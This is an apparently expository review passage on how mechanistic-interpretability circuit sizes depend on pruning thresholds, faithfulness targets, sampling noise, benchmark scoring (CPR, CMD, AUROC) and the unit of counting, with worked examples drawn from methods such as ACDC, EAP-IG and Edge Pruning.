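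A frontier still contains several candidates, so the researchers kept only those whose circuit retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy, had a KL divergence below 0.5, and fell within the size range they expected for that model. A person then picked one threshold per model from the remaining candidates.

| Model | Edges in the graph | Chosen τ | Edges kept | Share | KL divergence | Edges kept at τ = 0.00063 |
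|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 436 | 32.9% | 0.24 | 590 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 1,396 | 12.2% | 0.28 | 1,396 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 3,444 | 4.3% | 0.29 | 2,073 |
| 1B | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 939 | 9.4% | 0.48 | 1,425 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2,097 | 2.6% | 0.50 | 2,097 |

The largest model's circuit has nearly five times as many edges as the smallest model's. Its share of all possible edges is still lower, 2.6% compared with 32.9%, because the number of possible edges grows even faster, from about 1,300 to about 80,600. The 1B model has fewer layers and heads than the 410M model, so its graph is much smaller and its circuit takes up a larger share of it.

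Comparing circuits found at different thresholds can also be misleading. The 410M and 1.4B models have graphs of exactly the same size. In the table, the larger model's circuit has only about 60% as many edges, but its threshold was also 2.5 times higher. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested neighbouring thresholds, so all five models can be compared at 0.00063, where the circuits of these two models have 2,073 and 2,097 edges. At the next threshold down, the larger model's circuit has more edges (3,770 against 3,444).

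The filters make the sizes even harder to interpret. If researchers reject circuits outside the size range they expected, the sizes of the remaining circuits are not evidence that they were right. The KL divergence limit of 0.5 probably mattered too, since the 1.4B model's circuit has a divergence of 0.499. Choosing a threshold this way is fine for studying something else, and these researchers mainly wanted to know whether circuits found on rare words also work on common ones. Raising or lowering τ by one step changed that result by at most 5.5 percentage points.

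The size was much less stable. A single step in τ changed the number of edges by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. Raising τ sixfold, from the threshold just below the chosen one to the one just above it, shrank the circuits by a factor of two to three. The three circuits for the 410M model have 5,949, 3,444 and 2,073 edges, with no sign of a plateau. Anyone who reports one of these as the circuit's size should therefore also report τ and the sizes at the neighbouring thresholds.

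Few researchers sweep the threshold, and computing time is one likely reason. The sweeps took about 289 of the study's 736 GPU hours, and each used only one version of the dataset. Retesting every edge, as ACDC does, seems to help, though. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while the same number of top-ranked edges from EAP-IG, which scores every edge on the intact model, kept only 2–15%.

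### Other ways to justify a cut-off

Most threshold methods score every component once, without retesting any, and keep those above a cutoff. The resulting circuit therefore depends heavily on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

Some thresholds are round numbers. Marks and colleagues, in their work on sparse feature circuits, keep the learned features whose estimated effect on the metric exceeds a fixed value, such as the 0.1 they used for their hand-labelled circuit. A fixed value is easy to report and repeat, but it is in the units of the metric. If the full model's logit difference is 6 on one task and 1.5 on another, an effect of 0.1 is less than 2% of the first and almost 7% of the second.

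Stating the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean effect removes the units, but makes the circuit depend on how many inactive edges the graph contains. The eight uneven edge scores from the first section (1.10, 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01) have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.37. A cut-off of two standard deviations above the mean is therefore about 1.12, and the circuit is empty. Adding 92 edges that have no effect lowers the mean to 0.03 and the standard deviation to 0.146. The cut-off falls to 0.32 and three edges pass, even though the model does exactly what it did before.

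The rule also guarantees a fairly small circuit, whatever the model. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a quarter of any set of numbers can lie two or more standard deviations from their mean, unless they are all equal. If a behaviour really depended on half the components, the rule would therefore always produce a circuit that was too small.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a threshold that depends on how many words are available to an attention head. Its method traces which earlier words each head draws on, using the threshold to identify unusually large attention weights. A head's weights over the available words sum to 1, so an even split over d words would give each a weight of 1/d. The paper sets the threshold at 2.5 times that weight, or 2.5/d, which is 0.25 for 10 words and 0.05 for 50.

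The figure of 2.5 comes from plots of the weights multiplied by d, in which the curve bends at about the same point across several models and tasks. The bend is a better basis for a threshold than a round number because it separates the many ordinary weights from a few exceptional ones. But locating the bend still takes judgment, and the paper uses 1.5 for a multilingual version of the names task. An unusually large attention weight also does not necessarily have a large effect on the output.

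Another approach is to keep the fewest components that together account for a chosen share of the total influence. Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, use this approach. Each graph traces how learned features contribute to a model's answer on a single prompt, and each feature gets a score for its influence on the output, both direct and through other features. The usual settings keep the smallest set of nodes that accounts for 80% of the total influence, then the smallest set of edges that accounts for 98% of the influence among the remaining connections.

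Because the cut-off is a share of the total influence, it doesn't depend on the units or on components with no influence. It also adapts to how widely the influence is spread. Reaching 80% of the total takes three edges on the uneven list above, but seven on the even list from the first section, which has eight edges at 0.375 each. The weakness is that the 80% refers to estimated influence rather than faithfulness. Faithfulness is measured by running the circuit with everything else ablated, and it can be far from 0.80 if the estimates are inaccurate or the effects aren't additive.

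### Cut-offs that control false positives

*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, adds a test that these rules lack, for whether an edge's score could be due to chance. It applies a single threshold to each edge's marginal contribution, or what the edge adds, and a second, statistical threshold. The statistical threshold is based on how often an edge would score as high by chance under the null hypothesis that it plays no real part.

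If none of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small had any effect, testing each at the usual 5% level would still pass about 1,625 of them by chance. The paper therefore controls the family-wise error, which is the chance of admitting even one false edge. This is stricter than the correction Kumar and colleagues used for their 15 settings, which allows a small share of false positives. The simplest way to control family-wise error is to divide 5% by the number of tests, which would require an edge in GPT-2 small to score about 4.8 standard errors from zero.

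Selecting edges with a statistical test makes it harder to keep a circuit small, because the circuit grows with the dataset as more data can confirm smaller effects. If an edge's effect has a standard deviation of 0.02 across examples, the standard error with 100 examples is 0.002, and only average effects above roughly 0.0096 pass. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.0002, and effects above 0.00096 pass. A second threshold on the contribution itself can stop this growth, but the researcher has to justify that threshold too, because the test only rules out edges that are probably noise and doesn't determine which real effects are too small to include.

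### How noise moves edges across the line

An edge's score varies from one example to the next, so the circuit depends on which examples the researcher averages over. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. When they calculated the exact effect of patching every edge in GPT-2 small, separately for each example, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean. With EAP, the fast approximation based on slopes, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

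Averaging shrinks this noise but does not remove it. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 examples still has a standard error of 10% of the mean. An error of that size doesn't matter for an edge far above the threshold, but an edge whose true score equals the threshold is about as likely to be dropped as kept.

A threshold turns these small errors into large differences between circuits. Suppose that 40 edges score high enough to always pass, and that 100 others score so close to the threshold that each passes half the time, independently of the rest. Two researchers with different samples will each get about 90 edges. Their circuits will share the 40 strong edges and about 25 of the others, and roughly 115 edges will appear in at least one circuit. The Jaccard index is then about 0.57, even though hardly any score differs much between the samples.

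Méloux and colleagues found a very similar number when they drew 100 resampled versions of each dataset, ran EAP-IG on every one, and compared the circuits. The average Jaccard index across three models and three tasks was 0.561. It was lower for the two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 than for GPT-2 small. The overlap was higher when they generated new datasets (about 0.79) or reworded the prompts (about 0.80).

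In these results, new data changed circuits less than resampled old data did, though it should change them at least as much. Méloux and colleagues suggest that sampling noise affects individual edges more than the general mechanism, but new datasets also contain sampling noise, so this doesn't fully explain the gap. Many of the circuits also worked badly. Those from resampled data disagreed with the full model's prediction on 44% of examples on average, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work well.

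The size of these circuits had little to do with how well they worked. On indirect object identification in the instruction-tuned Llama model, five configurations of the method returned circuits with 3 to 12 edges. All five disagreed with the full model on 69% of examples.

The Jaccard index also weights all edges equally. In the invented case above, both circuits contain the same 40 most important edges and differ only in marginal ones. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a measure weighted by importance might reveal such a stable core. They recommend reporting the overlap across at least 100 resamples and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

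ACDC measures the effect of each deletion directly, but its circuits still change with the choice of examples. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their extraction with new random words of similar frequency, the average overlap between circuits was 0.80 in the smallest Pythia model and 0.39 in the largest. Their software used 64 examples for the largest model and 256 for the smallest, which may explain part of the difference. Dropping edges whose sign is uncertain, as Nikankin and colleagues did with bootstrapped scores, doesn't help much. This removes edges that might have no effect, but the edges that make a threshold unreliable have a clear effect close to τ.

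*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a scoring method called CEAP and treats EAP-IG as a noisy version of it. On four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, CEAP's circuits overlapped across resampled datasets at least about as much as EAP-IG's and matched the full model about as well. Those comparisons fixed the number of edges in advance, so they show that the ranking became steadier but don't directly test a threshold. A steadier ranking should also help when edges are chosen by threshold.

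Some of the variation comes from real differences between prompts rather than noise. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, prompts for the same task tend to activate different circuits when their templates differ. If an edge has an effect of 0.02 in one of four templates and none in the others, its average effect is 0.005, and a threshold of 0.01 removes it from the circuit for the task as a whole. More examples would only make that average more precise. The paper's method therefore searches for a separate circuit in each template.

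## Asking for a level of performance and scoring circuits at every size

A performance target calls for the smallest circuit that works well enough. If |C| is the number of edges in circuit C and f(C) is its faithfulness, the problem is to

minimise |C| subject to f(C) ≥ f*,

where f* is the target, such as 0.9. The resulting size is easier to interpret than one that comes from a budget or a threshold, because anyone who reads that a circuit has 200 edges also knows what those edges achieve.

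A real model has too many subsets of edges to test them all, so the size of the circuit a search finds is only an upper limit on the smallest size that meets the target. A better search may find a smaller circuit. If the aim is to reproduce the model's behaviour, the target also needs an upper limit on faithfulness, such as 1.1, because otherwise a circuit with a faithfulness of 2 would pass.

### What a higher target costs

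Raising the target from 90% to 99% cuts the share of performance that the circuit may leave unexplained tenfold, from 10% to 1%. How many more edges this takes depends on the shape of the faithfulness–size curve, which plots the faithfulness of the best circuit found at each size.

Two invented behaviours show how the unexplained share can shrink as a circuit grows. In the short-tailed one, every 90 edges added to the circuit remove nine-tenths of the share still unexplained. In the long-tailed one, a circuit with n edges leaves a share of 10/(10 + n) unexplained, so a few edges explain a lot and very many others each explain a little.

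| Faithfulness target | Edges needed, short tail | Edges needed, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 28 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 63 | 40 |
| 0.90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 118 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 180 | 990 |

Raising the target from 0.90 to 0.99 doubles the size of the short-tailed circuit and multiplies the size of the long-tailed one by 11. Which behaviour appears to have the smaller circuit also depends on the target. The long-tailed circuit is smaller at 0.80, the two are the same size at 0.90, and the short-tailed circuit is smaller at 0.99. A claim that one behaviour is more localised than another therefore needs evidence from more than one target.

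The choice of metric matters as much as the target level. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues looked for circuits in CodeLlama-13B that evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". When the prompt gave only an instruction, the full model, which has 3.9 million edges, was right 82% of the time, and a circuit with 1,041 edges was right 79.25% of the time. But the circuit gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of the prompts, so a target of 95% agreement would have required a different circuit. Accuracy hides part of this disagreement because the circuit answers some prompts correctly that the model gets wrong, which offsets some of its errors on prompts the model gets right.

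### Learning a gate for every edge

The searches in the previous two sections score or test edges one at a time. Learned masks are an alternative that adjusts all the edges together, so the value of an edge depends on which others are currently in the circuit. The method of Bhaskar and colleagues, called Edge Pruning, works as follows:

1. Freeze the model's weights and give every edge a gate between 0 and 1. A gate of 1 leaves the edge alone, a gate of 0 patches it, and anything in between mixes the normal and corrupted signals.
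2. At each training step, draw every gate at random from a distribution with one adjustable number. The distribution runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and the method sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so many gates end up fully open or fully closed.
3. Estimate how many gates are open by adding up each gate's probability of being open. An actual count jumps from one whole number to the next, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow, but this relaxed count changes smoothly.
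4. Adjust the numbers to reduce the KL divergence between the circuit and the model, plus a term that depends on the relaxed count.
5. After training, round each gate to 0 or 1. The edges with open gates are the circuit.

The term in step 4 determines which kind of stopping rule the method follows. Bhaskar and colleagues set out to find the circuit with the lowest KL divergence among those that remove at least a chosen share of the edges, and this is a budget. Their term is

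λ₁ · (t − s) + λ₂ · (t − s)²,

where s is the share of edges removed so far and t is the target share. Training raises the two weights λ₁ and λ₂ for as long as s falls short of t. The control is looser than in top-k selection, since runs usually end slightly below t. They even recommend setting t above 1, which no circuit can reach, to keep up the pressure to remove edges.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, put gates on the model's individual weights as well as its edges. Their method, DiscoGP, has no target share. It minimises

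faithfulness loss + λc · completeness loss + λs · sparsity loss.

The first loss is low when the circuit gives the same answer as the model. The second is low when everything outside the circuit does no better than chance, and the third is the average openness of the gates. With a fixed λs, opening one more gate in a graph of E edges adds λs/E to the total loss, and training keeps the gate open only if that lowers the other two losses by more. For λs = 1 and 32,000 edges, the added loss is about 0.00003. A fixed penalty is therefore a kind of threshold, much like ACDC's τ, except that training can reopen a gate it closed earlier.

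Neither of the two original methods has a performance target. A researcher can still aim for one with either method by repeating the training with different penalties and keeping the smallest circuit that meets the target, but each attempt requires a full training run.

Learned masks did well in the 2024 comparisons, particularly on varied data. On indirect object identification with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning's circuit with 1.2% of GPT-2 small's edges was as faithful as ACDC's with 3.2%. When Bhaskar and colleagues gave each method 200 examples and had it keep 3.4% of the edges, the KL divergence was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, ACDC over five hours and EAP 21 seconds. With a single template, Edge Pruning was only slightly better than the other two methods, and only in very small circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that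 scoring edges separately is good enough when the task is that simple.

Yu and colleagues found a larger difference on the same task. DiscoGP's circuit gave the right name every time with 2.0% of the edges and 1.8% of the weights, while ACDC's circuit, with 2.5% of the edges, was right 51.6% of the time, which is about chance. Part of this gap comes from the test, which set everything outside the circuit to zero. DiscoGP trained under that condition, whereas ACDC normally selects edges by patching in activations from a corrupted input.

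### Three searches for a faithfulness of 0.9

*MechRL* does have an explicit performance target. It trains a policy, a network that chooses the next action, to remove edges from GPT-2 small in batches. The reward at each step is the change in

w · (1 − k/K) − λ · max(0, τ − f),

where k is the number of edges left, K is the 3,000 candidates it starts from, f is the current faithfulness and τ is the target. The second term is zero whenever the circuit meets the target. Because λ is large compared with w, removing more edges can't make up for missing the target.

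*MechRL* then compares three methods on ten behaviours and looks for circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. For ACDC, it tries three thresholds and takes the smallest circuit that qualifies. For EAP-IG, it adds edges with the greedy search of Hanna and colleagues until the circuit qualifies. The table shows six of the behaviours, with each circuit's faithfulness in brackets.

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | EAP-IG: edges | Learned policy: edges | Model runs for ACDC |
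|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 67 (0.94) | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) | 4,155 |
| Greater-than | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) | 4,383 |
| Acronyms | 103 (0.94) | 100 (0.91) | 445 (0.96) | 3,401 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (0.93) | 3,000 (just under 0.90) | 290 (0.92) | 7,682 |
| Indirect object identification | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) | 11,918 |
| Country and capital | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) | 5,171 |

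ACDC returned the smallest faithful circuit of the three methods on eight of the ten behaviours. The paper reports nine, which is correct only if ACDC is compared with the policy alone, because EAP-IG's circuit for acronyms is three edges smaller than ACDC's. On the remaining behaviour, naming a country's capital, ACDC never reached the target. The paper takes this as a sign that even ACDC cannot capture some behaviours, but the lowest threshold tested was 0.001, and a lower one would have kept more edges.

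To find its small circuits, ACDC needed between 3,401 and 19,940 runs of the model per behaviour, compared with about 2,500 for the policy and none for EAP-IG once it has its scores. The policy's figure excludes the roughly 600,000 runs used to train it and about 40,000 more for each of the seven behaviours that were new to it. Counting those additional 40,000, ACDC needed fewer runs than the policy on each of the seven.

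The circuits are also less evenly matched than one would expect from a shared target. The policy aimed for a point just below the best faithfulness its candidates allowed, rather than for 0.9, and on the gendered pronoun task it reached 0.99 with 390 edges. ACDC's circuit reached 0.94 with 67 edges. Since the last few percent of faithfulness can require the most edges, the policy probably needed some of its extra edges to reach the higher score. The syllogism task is a fairer comparison because both circuits score close to 0.92, and ACDC's is still less than half the size of the policy's.

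On the syllogism, EAP-IG needed at least 28 times as many edges as ACDC to do the same job in the same model. A researcher who had run only EAP-IG might have concluded that the behaviour is spread over much of the network.

A target of 0.9 is also less strict here than it is with the logit difference. *MechRL* defines faithfulness as 1 − KL/KL₀, where KL₀ is the divergence with every edge patched. Near a perfect match, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in the model's predictions. If that held all the way to the empty circuit, a circuit scoring 0.9 would leave a shift of √0.1, or about 32% of the full one, and would score about 0.68 on a measure that changes in proportion to the shift. The square rule is only approximate that far from a perfect match, but the direction of the difference is clear.

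### Scoring a method over all sizes

The result of a comparison could change with the target, just as the two invented behaviours swapped order between 0.80 and 0.99. Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a target by having each method produce a series of circuits, from very small to the full model, and scoring the series.

They define two scores because some researchers want only the components that help the model do the task, while others also want the harmful ones. If Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the scores are

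CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and zero is best. If all of a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 2, its CPR would be 2, which is excellent. Its CMD would be 1, which is worse than the CMD of random selection.

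Testing every size is impractical, so the benchmark uses ten, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joins the faithfulness values with straight lines. By the trapezoidal rule, the area under the line between two neighbouring sizes is the distance between them multiplied by the average of their faithfulness values. If a method's faithfulness is 0.8 at 20% of the edges and 1.0 at 50%, this interval adds 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to its score.

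The table shows this calculation for two invented methods, P and Q. The last column gives each size's weight, which is half the distance to the size below plus half the distance to the size above.

| Share of edges kept | Faithfulness, P | Faithfulness, Q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2% | 0.85 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 0.5% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.0075 |
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
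| 5% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.075 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| **CPR** | **0.924** | **0.947** | |
| **CMD** | **0.075** | **0.052** | |

Q does better on both scores, but P reaches a faithfulness of 0.9 with 0.5% of the edges (about 160 in GPT-2 small), while Q needs between 5% and 10% (at least 1,600). Most people looking for a circuit to study would choose P.

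The reason is that the scores measure size on a linear scale. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges account for half the area, while those with 0.1% to 1%, the range that includes most published circuits of GPT-2 small, account for about 0.9%. The full model's faithfulness is 1 by definition, so the most influential measurement is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps half of all the edges, which has a weight of 0.4 even though nobody would try to interpret that circuit.

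A logarithmic scale would give equal space to each tenfold increase in size, so the range from 0.1% to 1% would make up a third of the area. The average distance from the full model would then be 0.11 for P and 0.55 for Q, reversing the result. This scale is no more objective than the linear one, but it suits anyone who cares about small circuits. Mueller and colleagues present their scores as capturing faithfulness and minimality together, but on the linear scale they capture minimality only weakly. They also note that the scores are more useful for comparing methods than as absolute measures.

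### What the benchmark found

Random circuits show what poor scores look like. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, randomly chosen edges have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. A method would get about the same scores if its circuits had zero faithfulness until they included half the edges, and faithfulness then rose in a straight line to 1.

Mueller and colleagues tested about ten methods on four models and four kinds of task, and EAP-IG did best on average. Its CMD was between 0.00 and 0.14 except on the hardest set of science questions. There it was 0.22, and the simpler EAP did slightly better at 0.18. Methods that select whole components instead of edges scored worse, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, probably because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges. Information flow routes, which uses the similarity between one component's output and the next one's input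 instead of patching, was sometimes worse than random.

Two results were surprising. Patching every edge individually, which EAP only approximates, did very well on GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but on the same task in Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.49, against 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given the slower method too few examples, and that even an edge's exact effect is little help in predicting what happens when many edges are removed at once. But the learned mask they tested, which does take many edges into account at once, was not the best method either. It matched EAP-IG on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small but was well behind on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5 (0.20 against 0.08).

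Many of the scores are too close together to separate the methods. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, five methods have a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03. A method whose circuits were useless at every size up to 2% of the edges, and perfect from 5% upwards, would have a CMD of 0.034, which the table would round to 0.03. Nothing suggests that the five methods fail this way, but a score of 0.03 doesn't rule it out, and 2% of the edges in GPT-2 small is already about 650 edges.

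The 2025 competition that Nikankin and colleagues entered used the same benchmark, and three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Arad and colleagues report that the best CPR scores came from an ensemble, which averaged the edge scores of three gradient-based methods and an Edge Pruning mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the ensemble had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, but both had a CMD of 0.03. The team tested the ensemble on only three model-task pairs, and on one of them, which used multiple-choice questions, CPR rose only from 1.16 to 1.19. Another team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On indirect object identification, this worked well in GPT-2 small (a CMD of 0.02) but badly in Qwen-2.5 (0.57).

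Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) have since raised CPR further with GIM, a method described in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Gradients can miss the importance of words that carry the same information. When an attention head splits its attention equally between two such earlier words and one loses its attention, the head shifts that attention to the other and its output doesn't change. The gradient for each word is therefore close to zero, although the head needs at least one of them. GIM corrects for this by estimating what would happen if several attention scores changed together. Its average CPR over 11 pairings was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.27 for random edges.

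GIM's CPR of 2.13 means that, averaged over sizes, its circuits outperform the full model by a factor of two. For one task in Gemma-2 the factor is 3.5. These scores don't show that GIM is more faithful than other methods, which is how Edin and colleagues describe it. Given the weights above, most of such a score must come from circuits with 20% to 50% of the edges, so a high CPR largely measures how well a method drops the edges that lower the model's performance. That is useful, and Edin and colleagues themselves suggest that GIM's advantage lies in telling helpful edges from harmful ones. On CMD, which does measure closeness to the model, GIM performed about as well as EAP-IG.

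### Comparing with circuits known in advance

All these scores measure how closely a circuit behaves like the model, and none can check whether it contains the right edges. To check that, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know. One source is Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the circuits of two such programs, one that reverses a list and one that tracks how often a symbol has appeared. However, compiled weights differ greatly from those of a trained model. InterpBench is therefore a set of transformers trained to follow known circuits while keeping their weights closer to those of ordinary models.

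If the true circuit is known, one can compute the edge AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

Mueller and colleagues trained one such model on indirect object identification. The version of EAP-IG that did best overall on CMD had an AUROC of 0.71, below plain EAP's 0.73. Information flow routes, which was among the worst methods on CMD, also scored 0.71. A second version of EAP-IG had the highest AUROC, 0.81. Exact patching scored 0.28, so it usually ranked edges outside the circuit above edges inside it. These results from a single model give some reason to doubt that the method with the most faithful circuits is also best at finding the right edges.

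In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph, on 25 models with known circuits. They then tested its predictions on 16 other models with known circuits, where its median AUROC was 0.946. Without any exchange between connected edges the median was 0.926, so most of the performance came from the features of individual edges. An existing technique that they adapted to fit each model separately did just as well, at 0.950. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to these partly artificial models. Extending the conclusions to ordinary language models would be hard, because training the network requires known circuits and nobody has them for those models.

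When the true circuit is small, a method can also have a high AUROC and still select mostly wrong edges. Suppose that 100 of a model's 10,000 edges belong to the true circuit, and that a cut-off captures 90 of them along with 5% of the rest. The AUROC could be about 0.93, yet the selected circuit would contain 90 correct edges and 495 wrong ones. AUROC measures how well a method ranks edges but doesn't determine which cut-off to use, so even a method that scores well on known circuits may return a circuit that is several times too large.

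### When faithfulness is unstable

A performance target gives a sensible size only if faithfulness rises fairly steadily as the circuit grows. Wu and Barez (2026) found in *Query Circuits* that it often doesn't when the circuit has to explain the answer to one prompt. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, using multiple-choice questions about marketing. As they added edges, faithfulness fluctuated widely and often went above 1 or below 0, so there was no particular size at which the circuit began to work.

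The formula causes trouble because it divides by the difference between the model's performance on the original and corrupted prompts. That difference is large and positive when averaged over hundreds of sentences about Mary and John, but it can be close to zero or negative on a single exam question. Wu and Barez measure performance as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

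| | Original prompt | Corrupted prompt | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, 5,000 edges | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| Question 2, 250,000 edges | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| Question 3, 5,000 edges | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 |

On the first question, the circuit differs from the model by only 0.14, but dividing by a difference of 0.12 gives a faithfulness of more than 2. A target of "at least 0.9" would accept the circuit, although it favours the right option and the model does not. On the second question, the model does better on the corrupted prompt than on the original. The circuit does worse than the model does on either prompt, yet its faithfulness is above 1.

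Wu and Barez propose a replacement called normalised deviation faithfulness, or NDF. In terms of the usual score it is

NDF = 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1).

NDF lies between 0 and 1, and it penalises a circuit equally for overshooting and undershooting. The three circuits score 0, 0.68 and 0. Averages over many questions are much more reliable with these bounds, because one extreme value can no longer dominate them. The denominator can still be small, though. An error of 0.14 gives an NDF of 0 on the first question but would give about 0.67 on the third, where the gap between the prompts is 0.43. NDF on a single question therefore still depends heavily on how much the corruption changed the model's answer.

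Wu and Barez used NDF to measure how many edges it takes to explain an answer to a question from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Ordinary EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges, or 52% of the model, to reach an average score of 0.6. They then reworded each question nine times, found a circuit for each of the ten versions, and kept the one that worked best on the original question. These circuits reached the same average with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model.

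The improved search cut the size by a factor of 40 with the same model, questions and target. Some of that reduction may be luck, since the best of ten attempts on a single question will look better on that question than on new ones. Wu and Barez examined this on an easier task, for one sentence about two names, and found that 66 edges appeared in all the 500-edge circuits they compared. That suggests a shared core, but most of each circuit's edges depend on the wording that produced them.

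## How the unit of counting and the method of removal change the size

Wu and Barez explained single exam answers with circuits of 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the edges in their model. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads, or 18% of the heads in their model, for sentences about Mary and John. We can't tell from the raw counts which circuit is smaller, because one counts edges and the other counts heads.

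The same circuit can look tiny or fairly large depending on the unit of counting. In a hypothetical three-edge circuit in GPT-2 small, the initial encoding of the text feeds an attention head in the third layer, that head feeds another in the ninth layer, and the second head feeds the output.

| Unit | In the circuit | In the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 2 | 144 | 1.4% |
| Numbers in the heads' outputs | 1,536 | 110,592 | 1.4% |
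| Weights | 393,216 | about 124 million | 0.3% |
| Edges | 3 | 32,491 | 0.009% |

A paper could truthfully report that this circuit takes up 1.4% of the model's heads or 0.009% of its edges, figures that differ by a factor of about 150. Shares of edges tend to be small because the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

### The weighted edge count

Some of the methods that Mueller and colleagues compared in their benchmark select edges, while others select whole components or single neurons. To put them on one scale, Mueller and colleagues convert everything into edges. Keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, and keeping some of its neurons counts as keeping the same edges in part. Arad and colleagues write the size as

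sum over edges (u, v) in the circuit of [ neurons kept in u / neurons in u ],

which they then divide by the number of possible edges. A neuron here is any single number in a component's output, and each output in GPT-2 small has 768.

The third-layer head has 335 outgoing edges: 324 to the query, key and value inputs of the 108 heads in later layers, ten to MLP blocks and one to the output. Keeping the whole head adds 335 to the circuit's size, and keeping 96 of its 768 neurons adds 335 × 96/768, or about 42. The ninth-layer head has 113 outgoing edges, so a method that selects both whole heads gets a size of 448, while a method that selects only one edge between them and one to the output gets a size of 2. The difference is fair because the first method lets both heads send their signals to every later component.

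Under this rule, early components count for far more than late ones. A head in the last layer has only two outgoing edges, so a circuit with five such heads has a size of 10. A circuit with one head from the third layer is over 30 times larger. Counting heads would reverse the ranking. The fraction also treats every neuron as an equal share of its component, which is a convention rather than a measurement. Extending this to learned features would be awkward, because doubling the number of features would halve the weight of each one.

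### Circuits made of neurons and circuits made of features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a single concept is often spread over many neurons, so many researchers have built circuits from learned features instead. They usually find these features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They expected these circuits to be much smaller than circuits of neurons.

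In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be small. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, in four kinds of sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each kind, they scored the units on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones, set the rest to their average values and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes, using neurons and SAE features as the units.

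Two changes closed the gap between them. One was where in the MLP block Arora and colleagues looked for neurons. An MLP block computes a long list of inner activations, passing each through a nonlinear function separately, and then mixes them into a shorter output. Earlier comparisons had used the output values, and circuits built from the inner activations were about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear function gives each inner activation its own role, whereas the output values are mixtures with no special meaning.

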